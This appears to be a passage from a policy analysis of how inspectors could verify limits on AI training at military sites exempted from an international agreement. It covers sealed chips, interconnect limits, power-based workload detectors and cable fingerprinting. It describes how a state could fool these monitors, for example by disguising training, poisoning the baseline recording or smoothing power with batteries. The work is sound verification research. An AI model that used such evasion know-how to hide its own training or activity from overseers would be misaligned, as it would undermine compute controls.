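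An enclosure that stored the number of operations and released only an agreed fact, such as whether any training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, would in principle restore the measurement that inspectors can make on returned fuel. A total would not be enough, because an army that ran its translation system on 100,000 chips for a year could use more than 10²⁷ operations without training anything. The enclosure would need to distinguish one long training run from millions of small jobs, across thousands of chips working together.

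Nobody has built these sealed chips yet. The H100's existing security features can verify work on a single chip, but not yet work spread over many chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Sealed chips would therefore be available in quantity around 2032 at the earliest, if serious development began now.

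A government might also try to break the seals. Ansari thinks a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but that doing so for thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory would be a greater danger, since it could affect every chip. He recommends aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. This seems a sensible standard for a withdrawal clause, because inspectors would examine the returned chips.

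The agreement could also let the army have its chips but make it hard to train a large model on them. Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run on small groups of chips. If the agreement divided the 100,000 chips into pods of 100, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods, a single pod could do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training in 90 days, far below the limit.

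Limits on the connections between pods are attractive for a military exclusion because inspectors would check the wiring and not the army's work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes such limits as relatively promising. But if inspectors checked the cables only before and after the withdrawal, the army could rewire the pods between inspections. To prevent that, someone would have to seal the connections, or manufacturers would have to build the limit into the chips, and no such chips exist.

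Training methods are also weakening this approach. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers in different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one case the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can match the best ones, so slow connections might still make a forbidden run take much longer. Nobody has worked out how slow the connections would need to be to prevent the largest training runs while still allowing other demanding work.

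### Checking what the chips are doing

The agency could also measure the electricity that chips use, because training and ordinary use produce different patterns. It would learn what type of work the chips were doing without seeing the model or the army's data, an approach similar to the information barriers proposed for submarine reactors.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They chose an outside probe because an operator could fake the chip's own reports or replay old ones.

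Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four methods of disguising training. Against three of them, an improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the samples. The fourth mixed small adjustments to a model with long periods of ordinary use, and the detector caught only 48 to 88 per cent of those samples. Adding a further rule raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even an undetected cheat would get less training done in 90 days.

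An army might accept this kind of check more readily than one that required it to describe its work. But the check would work best if the clause banned all training at exempt sites. If the army could lawfully train small models, detecting training would not show whether the state was breaking the limit. The agency would also need access to the chips to install its probes, and probably a permanent presence afterwards.

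*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a stricter method, also on one chip. The operator declares every type of work, the inspector records its electrical pattern, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does something else. In one day's recordings, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

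This method conflicts with a military exclusion because it depends on a full declaration of the chips' work. If the army kept one type of work secret, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the chips did it, and the state could blame that work for alarms caused by training. If inspectors let the army alone make the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the state could slip some training into it. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to that recording made the monitor miss every sample from one run that hid training beside ordinary requests, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the recording being made, which is the kind of access that an army would want the exclusion to prevent.

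The monitoring would also be difficult to scale up. If each chip's monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separate monitors would raise about 11,000 an hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. An agency could investigate only a tiny fraction of these alarms, so it would have to combine the signals or monitor a sample of chips.

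A power meter on the cable that supplies the whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for power rising and falling regularly, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations by greatly varying the work in each step, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs.

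In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model with that disguise than without it. If the same held for a large run, the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example would achieve only as much as an ordinary run of 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The meter would work well alongside a reported number of chips. Suppose it showed the training pattern on 20 of the 90 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, the state's 100,000 chips could have done about 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training on those days, which is within the limit. Inspectors would have a much tighter upper bound than the notice alone provides, without entering the building.

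However, Kimpson and colleagues used no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can trigger their detector. Their standard simulation also assumes that the power pattern reaches the meter unchanged, but a military site with large batteries might be able to smooth it out. The agency should test the meter on real data centres, with operators trying to fool it, before an agreement relies on it.

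None of these methods would stop a state from copying a model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on a data centre's communication cables that would compute a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving. An inspector could later demand the original data behind a fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. At a civilian data centre, the devices could expose a model being sent to an army over the cables, but not one carried out on a disk. At an exempt site, the army would probably refuse to hand over the data.

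Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could evade both chip-based checks and outside sensors until research advances substantially. They suggest that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology. These methods would be weaker at a military site, where employees who told a foreign inspector about a secret project could go to prison.

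An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on counting chips, inspecting them before and after withdrawal, and measuring power use from outside. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the authority to close its gaps later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones. For a military exclusion, that would mean starting with a low cap on withdrawn chips and raising it once sealed counters or power meters had proved reliable. Starting with a high cap and adding monitors later would be much harder to negotiate, because an army that already had 100,000 unmonitored chips would have little reason to accept monitors on them.
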